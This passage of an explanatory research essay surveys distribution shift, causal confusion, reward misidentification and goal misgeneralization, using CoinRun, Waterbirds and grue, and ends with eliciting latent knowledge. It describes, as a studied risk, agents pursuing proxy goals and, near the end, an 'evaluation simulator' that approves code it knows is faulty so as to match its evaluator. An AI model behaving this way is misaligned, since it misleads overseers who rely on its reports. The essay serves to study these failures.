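Reweighting was less reliable in a task that involved judging whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, where words such as "never" tend to go with contradiction. Equal sampling gave 64.8 per cent accuracy in the worst group, slightly below the 66.4 per cent from ordinary training. Group DRO reached 77.7 per cent.

Even on Waterbirds, the method worked well only with limits on how closely the network could fit its training data. In an earlier comparison without these limits, the ordinary network classified every training image correctly, including waterbirds on land, but got only 60.0 per cent of the worst group right in the test. It had presumably memorised the exceptions while still relying on the background for new images. When the researchers made memorising harder by adding a strong penalty on large weights, worst-group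 accuracy fell to 21.3 per cent with ordinary training but rose from 76.9 to 84.6 per cent with group DRO. So the training data contained images that distinguished the bird from the background, but whether they changed what the network learned depended on how it was trained.

### Invariant risk minimization

Group DRO needs a label for the background of every training image. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposes a method of the same name that only needs the data to be separated into environments, which are batches collected under different conditions. Suppose that 80 per cent of the cows photographed in one country stand on green pasture, and 90 per cent in another. The link between cows and grass is strong in both countries, but its strength varies, while the shape of a cow does not. Mixing the two sets of photographs, which is normal practice, loses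 the information about this difference.

The method looks for a representation Φ, which summarises the input, and a classifier *w*, which turns the summary into an answer. It minimises the total error over all environments, on the condition that *w* is a best possible classifier for Φ in each environment separately. A summary that includes the grass tends to violate this condition, because the best use of that information differs between the two countries. In practice, the researchers replaced the condition with a penalty for departing from it.

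They tested this on images of handwritten digits. The label was whether the digit was 5 or higher, but they deliberately reversed a quarter of the labels, so shape predicted the label 75 per cent of the time. They coloured the images so that colour matched the label in 80 per cent of cases in one training environment, 90 per cent in the other, and only 10 per cent in the test. Ordinary training achieved 87.4 per cent accuracy in training and 17.1 per cent in the test, as one would expect from a network relying on colour. Invariant risk minimization achieved 70.8 and 66.9 per cent, not far below the 75 per cent maximum for a rule based on shape.

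Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out when the method can be expected to succeed. In their model, each input combines features that have a fixed relation to the label and "environmental" features whose relation to the label varies between environments. They assume unlimited data from each environment. If the inputs are a linear function of these features and the predictor is also linear, the method finds the right predictor when there are more environments than environmental features. Otherwise, its solution relies on the environmental features, and a predictor that uses only those features can even have a lower training error than the right one.

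The coloured digits were an easy case by this count, with two environments and one misleading feature. Natural images could have very many misleading features.

The result is worse without the linear assumption. Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that a predictor can nearly satisfy the method's penalised objective and behave almost exactly like the right predictor on the training environments, yet give the same answers as an ordinarily trained one on nearly all inputs from a sufficiently different environment. If the misleading correlations are reversed in that environment, its accuracy is close to zero. The method therefore offers protection only when the training environments roughly cover the ones the model will meet, so statistical distance still matters, although the method was supposed to make it less important.

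Invariant risk minimization fails on CoinRun for a simpler reason. The coin is at the end of every training level, so touching the coin and reaching the end predict the reward equally well in every environment, however the levels are divided, and both relations are invariant. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) makes the general point that the method can fail when the training environments are not diverse enough to identify the right invariances.

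### When the correlation is perfect

Later work has challenged the idea that finding what is invariant is enough. Several large comparisons have found that ordinary training, with careful model selection, often does as well as methods designed for distribution shift. Reddy and colleagues attribute this to hidden confounders. In one of their simulations, the response rises with the input within every environment, but environments with higher inputs have lower responses overall. Ordinary regression, invariant risk minimization and group DRO all learned that the response falls as the input rises. Summary statistics of each environment, such as its average input, helped recover the true direction. Their proofs also imply that a good predictor sometimes has to learn relations specific to an environment. This objection is weaker for CoinRun, where the intended rule is the same everywhere.

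*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Zaazou and Thomas, 2026) studies the version of the problem closest to CoinRun. In the usual Waterbirds data, bird and background agree in 95 per cent of the training images. The paper also uses a version in which they always agree, so no training image separates them. Ordinary training of a final classifier on top of CLIP, a widely used image model, gave a worst-group accuracy of 61.6 per cent on the usual data and 24.5 per cent on the perfectly correlated data. Random guessing would give 50 per cent. A leading remedy, which retrains only the network's last layer, reached 91.3 per cent on the usual data, but it needs examples from the rare groups, and the perfectly correlated data has none.

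Their own method reached 92.1 and 91.8 per cent. Before training on Waterbirds, they cut birds out of photographs and pasted each one onto many random backgrounds. For each bird, they averaged CLIP's internal representations of the composites, which mostly cancels out the backgrounds, and then trained the model to give every composite of that bird the average representation. A model trained on the same composites in the ordinary way, with the correct labels, reached 71.4 per cent under the perfect correlation, so the extra images alone did not explain the result.

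This is an impressive result, but the researchers knew in advance that the background was irrelevant, and they made the images that the training data lacked, in which the background varied independently of the bird. As they acknowledge, the method also requires a misleading feature that can be physically separated from the object, so it would not work for a correlation between hair colour and gender in photographs of faces. The equivalent for CoinRun would be to generate pictures with the coin in many places, which a designer would do only after realising that the coin's position might be a problem.

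Other recent work suggests that getting the group proportions right is not enough either. *Mind the Tail* (2026) compares ways of choosing a small training set from Waterbirds. Random selection gave a worst-group accuracy of 52.3 per cent, and matching the group proportions of a better selection method raised this to 63.7. With those proportions fixed, choosing the hardest images in each group lowered it to 52.2. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within the smallest group between training and test, and most existing methods lost worst-group accuracy. It also notes that Waterbirds mislabels three landbird species as waterbirds, so small differences between methods deserve little weight.

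The problem persists in general-purpose models. *SpurLens* (2025) found significant gaps on Waterbirds in every multimodal language model it examined, although nobody had trained these models on the benchmark's correlation. The paper cautions that the pasted images look artificial, which may cause some of the errors.

### Choosing a remedy, and knowing the groups

The main attraction of this view for a safety check is that a diagnosis should lead to a remedy, but in CoinRun the first two diagnoses lead to the wrong remedies. "Covariate shift" suggests reweighting the training levels, which cannot help when none of them has the coin in the middle. "Concept shift" suggests correcting the rewards, which were already correct. "Spurious correlation" is more useful because it calls for levels where the coin is not at the right-hand end, but unlike the other two, it requires someone to name the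 coin and the right-hand end as separate features.

Researchers have tried to reduce how much they need to know about the groups beforehand. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) ranks methods by how much group information they use. Group DRO uses group labels for both the training images and the validation images used for tuning, and reaches 91.4 per cent accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds. JTT, which uses group labels only for validation, reaches 86.7 per cent. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) tries to find the groups without group labels.

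Yet that paper, too, measures success mainly by the lowest accuracy across groups that people defined in advance. Without such groups, someone testing the original Waterbirds network would have seen 97 per cent accuracy and had no reason to look at waterbirds on land.

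## Causal confusion and the causal view of shift

Causal confusion occurs when a learner relies on a correlate or an effect of the right action instead of its cause. A model makes this kind of mistake when it identifies waterbirds by the water in the background, which often appears with waterbirds but doesn't make a bird a waterbird. The standard example comes from de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine's *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019). In imitation learning, a model learns by copying an expert. The simplest version, behavioural cloning, treats every moment of a recorded demonstration as a labelled example, where the input is what the expert saw and the correct output is what the expert did.

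Suppose two networks learn to drive from the same recordings. The first gets images that show the windshield and the dashboard, and the second gets the same images with the dashboard masked. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The first network can get a low training error by braking whenever the light is on, but on the road the light stays off until the network brakes, so the extra information makes its driving worse. The second network has to brake in response to pedestrians, and it drives well.

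### Imitators that copy an effect

To test this, de Haan and colleagues used five standard control tasks: a car that must build up speed to climb a hill (MountainCar), a hopping robot (Hopper) and three Atari games. They trained networks on two versions of each task, one with the expert's previous action included in the input and one without it. In the Atari games, the previous action appeared as a small number on the screen. The networks and demonstrations were otherwise the same, and all the networks predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. But when the networks performed the tasks themselves, those given the previous action earned less reward. Some needed many more demonstrations to catch up, and others never did. In Pong, the networks given the previous action played worse even though they had lower held-out error.

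The paper also cites driving-simulation results from Dequan Wang and colleagues. A network that was given the car's recent path predicted held-out driving better than one that was not (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better). But it drove only about half as far and averaged 6.49 collisions against the other network's 3.38, although the collision counts varied widely.

Recorded data could not show which feature was responsible for the failure. In MountainCar, the previous action shared 0.654 bits of information with the expert's next action, while one of the two true causes shared only 0.377. The usual statistical test checks whether a feature still adds information once the previous state and action are known. Each of the three features added less than 0.03 bits, because the previous state and action already determine the current state, so the test would have wrongly rejected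 all three as causes.

The first step of the proposed remedy is to learn a policy for every possible set of causes of the expert's action. If the input has *n* features and each may or may not be a cause, there are 2^*n* possible causal graphs, which are diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. A single network learns the policies for all of these graphs. During training, a random mask hides some of the features, and the network receives the mask along with the remaining features, so it learns how to act under each graph.

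The second step chooses among these policies by intervention, either by running some of them and recording the total reward or by asking the expert what to do in the states where the policies disagree most. Because the number of graphs quickly becomes enormous as features are added, the method assumes that each feature changes a graph's score by a fixed amount, and estimates those amounts from the trials.

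In MountainCar and Hopper, running the policies and querying the expert both identified the true causes, and running the policies took tens of episodes. DAgger, an older method that queries the expert about states the learner reaches, needed hundreds of queries in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper to reach similar rewards. In the Atari games, running the policies helped every time, but querying the expert did not work. The method needs features that separate causes from correlates. Scrambling the three MountainCar features together lowered the reward after expert queries from −140 to −165.

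In both cases the candidates came from the demonstrations, and choosing among them required information from outside the demonstrations. Later methods require less, but someone still has to identify the misleading feature or create situations that expose it. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) needs no access to the environment during training, because it assumes from the start that the previous action is the misleading feature. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) needs neither an expert to question nor a reward, but it does require the ability to set the system's starting state.

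### The feedback explanation

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) instead attributes the same failures to covariate shift that the policy itself causes. In the paper's example, a car approaches a yellow light. A human driver who is braking will usually still be braking a moment later, so the previous action predicts the current one almost perfectly. If the learner brakes by mistake, that mistake becomes part of its next input, and it keeps braking.

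They also dispute the causal diagnosis. De Haan and colleagues treat the previous state and action as a confounder, which influences both the current input and the expert's next action. But every relevant variable in these experiments was observable, so cloning would recover the expert's policy given unlimited data covering every situation and a model that can represent that policy. The failures must therefore come from too little data or too limited a model.

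The damage grows with the length of the task. Suppose a clone differs from the expert with probability ε at each of *T* steps. If its mistakes had no lasting effect, it would make about *T*ε of them. But one mistake can take it into states the expert never demonstrated, where it may go wrong at every remaining step, so the total can reach the order of *T*²ε. For *T* = 100 and ε = 0.001, this is on the order of 10 wrong steps instead of about 0.1.

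Spencer and colleagues distinguish three regimes. In the table, *C* is the largest ratio, across states, of the learner's visit frequency to the expert's, and *u* is the largest loss that one wrong action can cause.

| Regime | Condition | Cost of plain cloning, relative to the expert | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | The model can represent the expert's policy | Close to zero with enough data | More demonstrations, a more flexible model |
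| Goldilocks | It cannot, but the expert sometimes visits every state the learner reaches | Up to *TCu*ε | Reweight the demonstrations, using a simulator |
| Hard | It cannot, and the learner reaches states the expert never visits | Up to *T*²ε | Ask the expert about the new states |

They found that the usual benchmarks belong to the easy regime. With 25 demonstrations in MountainCar, the expert scored −99.6, a plain clone −107.8 and a clone that also saw the previous action −105.4, so the extra input did no harm. In two harder robot simulations, the extra input lowered the average score, but the drop was smaller than the variation in scores. They have a proof for their own reweighting method but little experimental support, because plain cloning left almost no room for improvement.

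For these benchmarks, the feedback explanation seems better. It also fits de Haan and colleagues' finding that more demonstrations sometimes closed the gap. Spencer and colleagues concede that cloning could fail even with unlimited data if the expert reacted to something the learner could not observe.

Both explanations predict a model that does well on held-out demonstrations and badly in use, but they differ on when this can happen. Feedback requires a loop from the model's outputs to its inputs. Causal confusion can cause a failure as soon as the correlation breaks, even in an image classifier whose answers have no effect on the next image. The CoinRun failure is of the second kind, because the researchers moved the coin before the agent took a step, and the agent had been trained by reward, so it had already experienced the consequences of its own mistakes.

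The easy regime is reassuring only while the environment stays the same. A clone that never errs in the expert's states stays in those states, so what it would do in other states doesn't matter until an outside change puts it there.

### Confusion in learned rewards

The same mistake can occur in the reward. In preference-based learning, people compare pairs of behaviours, and a model learns a reward *r* that makes their choices probable. The usual formula for the probability that someone prefers *B* to *A* is

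*P*(*B* preferred to *A*) = e^*r*(*B*) / (e^*r*(*A*) + e^*r*(*B*))

A policy then trains on the learned reward. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested this with simulated robots. They generated 52,326 comparisons from a known true reward, so they could check what the model had learned.

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success of policy trained on learned reward | Success of policy trained on true reward |
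|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward was higher for the failing policy than for the successful one, so the fault lay in the reward and not in the reinforcement learning. In the reaching task, fast joint movement was correlated with slightly higher reward in the training data, and the robot learned to fold its arm and spin. In the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front in most recordings. The model rewarded a lower signed distance between spoon and mouth instead of a lower absolute distance, so moving the spoon behind the patient's head scored better than feeding the patient.

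The feeding robot shows that relying on causal features is not enough. Its model used the position of the spoon, which does matter to the patient, but learned the wrong rule for it. When Tien and colleagues removed the non-causal features, the reaching robot improved almost in proportion to the number removed, but the feeding robot did not benefit.

Accuracy on held-out comparisons also did not reliably predict how well the resulting policy performed. In tests with noisy preferences, some reward models with 99.5 per cent accuracy led to worse policies than models trained on less data with 98.5 per cent accuracy. Learning the reward also took more information than performing the task. When the reward model could not observe the food, the feeding robot's success rate fell from 97.3 to 4.0 per cent, while a policy trained on the true reward achieved 99.0 per cent without observing the food.

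In these experiments, the search for reward caused the distribution shift by leading the policy to states that the model overrated. So causal confusion combined with a form of feedback. A penalty for straying from the training data, which the statistical-distance view would recommend, made performance worse in the one version tested.

This is not quite goal misgeneralization as in CoinRun, where the reward was correct throughout training, but the results can look alike. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) points out that earlier work treated causal confusion as a reason agents fail to learn goal-directed behaviour at all, although it can also make them pursue the wrong goal.

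In *GIFT*, Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026) try to tie a robot's reward to what the person demonstrating a task intended. Suppose someone shows a robot how to pack a paintbrush for an art class, and the robot must later choose among new objects. A program that compares images may pick a dish scrubber, and one that compares words may pick a toothbrush, but the right choice for the class is modelling clay. Their method gives a language model the person's demonstrations along with other movements in the same scene, and prompts it to infer the intention that explains the difference. The language model then matches each new object to a training object with the same role, or marks it as irrelevant, and the robot applies its old reward unchanged.

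Across four simulated tasks and more than 50 new objects, the method beat the next best one at predicting which of two behaviours the person would prefer, by about 20 per cent on the two harder tasks and 7 per cent on the two easier ones. Without the inferred intention, the same language model overlooked many relevant objects when the objects were chosen to mislead.

But the demonstrations do not determine the intention. A paintbrush fits both "pack art supplies" and "set aside painting supplies", while clay fits only the first. The language model chooses between such intentions using general knowledge of what people usually want. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that it may choose the wrong level of generality, and that the method does not yet abstain when it is uncertain.

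### Shift as intervention

The causal view also offers a definition of shift. A causal Bayesian network divides the probability of a situation into one factor for each variable, given its direct causes:

*P*(*v*₁, …, *v*ₙ) = *P*(*v*₁ | causes of *v*₁) × … × *P*(*v*ₙ | causes of *v*ₙ)

An intervention replaces one or more of these factors and leaves the others unchanged. For example, forcing the brake light on replaces the rule that determines the light, but not the rule by which the driver decides to brake. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) likewise defines a shift as a change in some of the environment's causal mechanisms. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (2020) explains why this view is attractive in practice: a learner with the right causal model would only have to update the mechanisms that changed. Some shifts don't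 fit the definition easily, such as when new variables appear or the way people select the data changes.

The causal view helps with CoinRun, where the moved coin could count as either covariate shift or concept shift. In a causal diagram of the game, touching the coin causes the reward, but reaching the right-hand end does not. Moving the coin changes the rule for where it is placed but not the rule for rewards. The diagram also distinguishes moving the coin from changing the background, because the coin's position affects the reward and the background does not.

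Yet the obstacles also affect the reward, and changing their positions from level to level didn't make the agent pursue a different goal. Moving the coin is different because it separates two goals that had always coincided. A causal diagram of the game doesn't show which goals an agent might have learned.

### What a robust agent must have learned

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that agents which cope with enough interventions must have learned about causes. Their agent makes one decision based on some of the environment's variables and receives a utility (a numerical measure of success). Its regret is how far its expected utility falls short of the best achievable. The interventions include fixing a variable at some value, shifting it by a constant amount (as when someone moves an object) and choosing at random among such changes. The agent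 is told which intervention has taken place. This makes its task easier, so it also needs any knowledge required here when it isn't told.

The theorem's two main conditions are that the agent's decision does not affect the variables that determine its utility, and that the best decision depends on the state of the environment. If the agent then chooses optimally under all these interventions, its choices are enough to reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities of everything that influences the utility, except in finely tuned cases. If its regret is at most a small δ, its choices allow an approximate reconstruction, with an error that grows in proportion to δ.

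The proof works by finding the points at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose the agent must decide whether to take an umbrella, and gets 1 for a correct choice and 0 for a wrong one. An observer wants to know the probability *p* that clouds lead to rain. The observer tells the agent that, with probability *q*, someone will force the sky to be cloudy, and that otherwise someone will prevent rain. The probability of rain is then *qp*, and an optimal agent switches to taking the umbrella when *qp* passes 0.5. If it switches at *q* = 0.625, *p* must be 0.5/0.625 = 0.8.

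An agent with regret of up to 0.04 may switch anywhere between *qp* = 0.48 and *qp* = 0.52, so the observer learns only that *p* lies between 0.768 and 0.832.

An Alignment Forum post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, gives the intuition for longer causal chains. To control its utility despite disturbances, an agent must account for the utility's direct causes, then their causes, and so on.

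"Learned a causal model" here means only that an observer can extract the model from the agent's choices. The agent need not store anything like a diagram. Low regret under every such intervention on every variable is also a very strong requirement.

Later work has relaxed some of the conditions. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, cover agents whose actions change their environment, as in CoinRun. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves related results for agents that choose partly at random and have low regret only on average over a set of test goals. He notes that no theorem of this type can show that an agent must make distinctions that its goals never test.

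### Knowing the causes and pursuing the wrong goal

Richens and Everitt keep the utility fixed and measure regret by it. If that utility is the intended goal, any agent that meets their condition already does nearly what its designers want under all the interventions. Because the theorem assumes agents that have kept their goal, it cannot show that an agent will keep it, or that a sufficiently robust agent understands its situation too well to confuse the coin with the wall.

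The same proof applies to a proxy goal. An agent that was nearly optimal at reaching the right-hand end of the level under every intervention would also have to know what causes it to get there. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an agent with an accurate causal model has enough information to find good policies for any utility that depends on the modelled variables. An agent could therefore know that only the coin gives reward and use that knowledge to plan a route past it. Better causal knowledge may turn capability failures into goal failures, since an agent that would have got stuck in a strange level can reach the wrong target instead.

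Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) make this limitation explicit in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call a training environment ambiguous between the intended utility and a rival if both have the same optimal policies in every training distribution. If pursuing the rival would score very poorly on the intended utility under some other distribution, a training method that could produce any agent optimal in training may produce one that pursues the rival under that distribution. The result follows almost directly from the definitions, and it gives no probability for the bad outcome. Real training methods are also more likely to produce some solutions than others. Still, the result shows that an agent's competence does not determine its goal.

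Causal knowledge should help more when the model has to learn the goal itself, as a reward model does. If comparisons between behaviours reflect what people want, a reward model that finds the true causes of those comparisons has found the intended goal, but the comparisons may reflect something else.

Friedl and colleagues give the example of an agent trained on a human engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct. The engineer's opinion directly causes each label, and the code's correctness is only one influence on that opinion. If all the training labels are right, "report whether the code is correct" and "report what the engineer would think" fit them equally well, and the two rules give different answers only on code whose faults the engineer would miss. If the training labels contain mistakes that follow a learnable pattern, the second rule earns more reward. Friedl and colleagues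 prove that every agent that is optimal for such a reward under all shifts will reproduce the evaluator's judgement, including its mistakes.

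## The case for underdetermination

In both the code example and CoinRun, training was compatible with two goals that called for different behavior only in situations it never included. The underdetermination view holds that this explains why some changes make a model pursue the wrong goal and others do not. On this view, a new situation threatens the intended goal if some rival goal that training left open calls for different behavior there. In any other situation, the model will do what its designers want, as far as its skills allow, whichever of the goals it has learned.

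On this view, a designer should judge a new situation by working out which other goals training left open and checking whether any of them would call for different behavior than the intended goal in that situation. How unusual the situation looks matters only indirectly.

### Three changes to CoinRun

Suppose an agent has learned to reach the right-hand end of a CoinRun level and never makes a mistake on the way. It scores 1 for each level in which it collects the coin and 0 otherwise. In training the coin is always at the right-hand end, so the agent's average score is 1, the same as for an agent that has learned to get the coin.

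Shift A replaces every background with one that could not have occurred in training, so the total variation distance is 1, the maximum. But the coin is still at the end of each level and both goals lead to the same actions everywhere, so the loss from having the wrong goal is zero.

Shift B keeps the old backgrounds and moves the coin to the middle in 5 per cent of levels. The other 95 per cent have the same distribution as before, so the distance is only 0.05. Touching the coin ends the level, so an agent whose goal is the right-hand end does best by jumping over a coin in the middle. It can therefore fail in every changed level, and its average score can drop to 0.95.

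Shift C moves the coin to the middle of every level. The distance is 1, as under Shift A, but now the agent can fail everywhere.

| Shift | Change | Total variation distance | Share of distinguishing levels | Largest loss from the wrong goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | New background in every level | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | Coin in the middle of 5% of levels | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| C | Coin in the middle of every level | 1 | 1 | 1 |

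For an agent with the skill to achieve either goal, the average loss from pursuing the wrong one is

share of distinguishing situations × average loss in those situations

Statistical distance limits the first factor because, if distinguishing situations never occurred in training, their share in use cannot exceed the distance between training and use. The agent's loss can reach that limit under Shift B. But the loss is 0 under Shift A even though the limit is 1, so knowing the distance does not help predict the loss there.

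The distance also doesn't measure the second factor. If the model lost 1,000 points instead of 1 for jumping over a coin in the middle, Shift B would lower its score by an average of 50 points per level, and the distance would still be 0.05.

The zero for Shift A measures only the effect of a wrong goal. New backgrounds can still cause a capability failure, as they did for Lee and colleagues' agent. Under Shift B, a real agent might do somewhat better than the table indicates, because it would run into some coins by accident. At the rate Armstrong and colleagues measured, it would miss the coin in about 2 per cent of all levels.

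### Goodman's emeralds

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described the underlying problem in lectures in 1953, later published in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (Goodman, 1983). Suppose that every emerald examined before some future time *t* was green. Goodman's word "grue" applies to things examined before *t* if they are green and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far is then grue as well as green. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the record equally well, but the first hypothesis predicts that the first emerald examined after *t* will be green, and the second predicts that it will be blue.

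Examining more emeralds before *t* does not help us choose between the hypotheses, because each emerald fits both. In the vocabulary of goals, the first distinguishing situation is an emerald that nobody examines until after *t*. Goodman concluded that recommending predictions based on past regularities is pointless without specifying which regularities: "Regularities are where you find them, and you can find them anywhere."

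The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* entry explains why "grue" cannot be dismissed as artificial just because its definition mentions a time. Let "bleen" apply to things examined before *t* if they are blue and to all other things if they are green. In a language whose basic colour words were "grue" and "bleen", "green" would be defined as "examined before *t* and grue, or not examined before *t* and bleen", so its definition would mention a time. The two languages are symmetrical, so the form of the words gives no reason to prefer either language.

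Goodman's own solution relies on how people have used words in the past. People have used "green" in far more predictions than "grue", which makes "green" better entrenched. When two hypotheses have the same record of success, Goodman prefers the one with the better entrenched words.

This works for emeralds but not for CoinRun. "Go right" is an ordinary description, at least as familiar as "get the coin", so neither overrides the other. Goodman calls a hypothesis nonprojectible if it conflicts with another hypothesis, both fit the evidence and have cases left to test, and neither overrides the other. By that standard, someone who had seen only the ordinary levels would not be entitled to predict either that the reward follows the coin or that it follows the wall.

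Goals also have contrived rivals, such as "get the coin until 2030 and avoid it afterwards". The main objection to the underdetermination view is based on the fact that anyone can invent such a rival for any training data. The CoinRun example does not depend on contrived rivals, because its rival goal is simple and the agent learned something like it.

### Many rewards for one behaviour

The same problem arises in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a reward function from good behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) noted that any observed policy is optimal under a large set of reward functions, and called this "degeneracy".

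Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish several reasons why observed behaviour doesn't identify a unique reward. A reward that is the same for every action makes all behaviour optimal, including whatever the observer saw. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which behaviour is optimal. Two substantively different rewards can also both make the observed behaviour optimal.

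Only the last of these matters for goal misgeneralization. An agent that gets 20 points for a coin behaves like one that gets 10 in every level. A constant reward does not predict any particular behaviour, so it does not count as a goal in the sense used here. But a reward for the coin and a reward for the right-hand end lead to the same behaviour in ordinary levels and different behaviour in others.

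Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward that best separates the observed policy from other, worse policies. In ordinary CoinRun levels, this would not distinguish a reward for reaching the coin from a reward for reaching the wall, because every policy earns the same amount under both. More data of the same kind would not help. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) characterises how much ambiguity about the reward remains for several kinds of data, including expert demonstrations and comparisons between behaviours. Several rewards can fit equally well even with unlimited data.

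Different data can help, however. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) studies agents with entropy regularization, which gives them a bonus for acting randomly. Such an agent takes better actions more often but does not always take the best one, so how often it chooses each action gives information about how much it prefers one option to another.

Suppose an agent must choose once between a coin and a wall, and picks each with a probability proportional to e raised to its reward. If it picks the coin 88 per cent of the time, the coin's reward exceeds the wall's by ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2. Adding the same number to both rewards would not change these probabilities, so an observer can learn the rewards only up to a constant. Cao and colleagues proved that an observer can recover such an agent's whole reward, up to a constant, from demonstrations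 in sufficiently different environments, or in a single environment under two different discount factors.

In an ordinary CoinRun level, the agent never has to choose between the coin and the wall. The observer needs a distinguishing situation, meaning a level that forces the choice.

### Ambiguous training environments

Friedl and colleagues' result on ambiguous training environments concerns training itself, unlike inverse reinforcement learning, in which an observer tries to infer a goal from behaviour. They write *U* for the utility that training rewards, *Ũ* for a rival utility, and *S* for the set of distributions available for training. They define an agent as a rule that selects a policy for every possible distribution, including those outside *S*.

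Goal-environment ambiguity means that *U* and *Ũ* have exactly the same optimal policies under every distribution in *S*. The rival *Ũ* substantially diverges from *U* if, under some distribution, every policy that is optimal for *Ũ* has an expected utility, measured by *U*, far below the best achievable.

The paper does not quantify "far below". In CoinRun, *U* would be the reward for the coin and *Ũ* a reward for reaching the right-hand end. The ordinary levels are ambiguous between them, and Shift C shows that they substantially diverge. Shift B alone might not show this, since it lowers the average score by at most 0.05. But the definition requires a large loss under only one distribution, so a designer cannot dismiss a rival reward just because it does little harm under the most likely shift.

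Friedl and colleagues' Lemma 1 states that if both conditions hold and training may output any agent that is optimal for *U* throughout *S*, it may output one that misgeneralizes. The proof has five steps.

1. Consider an agent that is optimal for *Ũ* under every distribution, in training and outside it.
2. In each training distribution, the same policies are optimal for *Ũ* and for *U*, so this agent is also optimal for *U* there.
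3. Training may output any agent that is optimal for *U* in training, so it may output this one.
4. Since *Ũ* substantially diverges from *U*, there is a distribution under which every policy that is optimal for *Ũ* is very suboptimal for *U*. It cannot be a training distribution, because in those the two goals have the same optimal policies.
5. Under that distribution, the agent pursues *Ũ* as well as possible and does very badly on *U*. It has kept its competence and pursues the wrong goal.

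The proof uses only the fact that the goals agree on the old distributions and disagree on the new one. It does not depend on how much the new distribution differs from the old ones, or in what way.

The definition of ambiguity requires the two goals to have exactly the same optimal policies. Koch and colleagues' keys-and-chests agent went wrong even though its goals did not meet this requirement, since an agent that cared only about keys would have had no reason to open chests in training. Exact ambiguity is therefore sufficient for the risk but not necessary. Further theorems and experiments are needed to determine how rare distinguishing levels can be before training stops picking out the intended goal.

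The assumption in the third step needs the most scrutiny. Friedl and colleagues call a training strategy "indifferent" between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may output either. This describes the developers' knowledge and does not imply that training chooses at random. The lemma applies even if a training method would produce the intended goal in 999,999 runs out of a million, as long as its developers cannot rule out the other outcome. It applies equally if the method would produce the intended goal only once in a million runs.

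The evidence that CoinRun agents tend to go right therefore comes from training them, not from the lemma. If developers knew enough about the learner to rule out the rival goal, the lemma would not apply, because its assumption would be false.

A stricter performance test does not remove the indifference. Friedl and colleagues describe a strategy that keeps training until the agent passes some threshold of capability. This strategy is not indifferent between an agent that passes and one that fails, but it is still indifferent between two agents that are both optimal in training, because both will pass. The results allow for methods that look at more than behaviour, and Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, to provide some of the feedback in training.

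### Truthful answers and the evaluator's answers

Friedl and colleagues developed this lemma for eliciting latent knowledge, a problem that Paul Christiano and colleagues posed in 2021. The task is to train a capable AI system to report what it believes, including about things its developers cannot check. A fact is latent for someone who has no direct access to it.

In one of the paper's examples, an AI system answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. No instrument records sunshine. The system may be able to infer from the other measurements whether the sun was shining, but the developers cannot check its answer, so they cannot directly reward it for being right.

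Feedback has to come from an evaluator, which may be a person or some other checking procedure. The evaluator makes a best guess at the correct answer, and the agent earns 1 if its answer matches that guess and 0 otherwise. Suppose the evaluator is right about every question in training but would be wrong about some questions outside it. Let *U* reward the answer most likely to be true, given what the agent observes, and let *Ũ* reward the answer the evaluator would give. These answers are the same throughout training, so the environment is ambiguous between the two goals. On a question the evaluator would get wrong, the true answer earns 1 under *U* and 0 under *Ũ*, and the evaluator's answer earns the reverse.

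Lemma 1 then implies that training may produce what Friedl and colleagues call an evaluation simulator, an agent that gives the answers its evaluator would accept. In the code example, this agent would approve a program with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice.

This result is more troubling than the one about evaluators who make learnable mistakes in training, because developers could respond to that one by correcting the labels. With perfect labels, a fully capable agent is no longer guaranteed to simulate the evaluator, but it still might.

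The problem also isn't that the agent doesn't know the answer. Friedl and colleagues define an honest answer as the agent's own best guess, which can be false. For example, a football referee who follows a mistaken linesman is honest without being truthful. But they prove that, under conditions like those of Richens and Everitt's theorem, a sufficiently capable agent's best guess will be correct if the available information is enough to determine the answer, so its honest answer will also be truthful. An evaluation simulator could therefore know that the program is faulty and still approve it.

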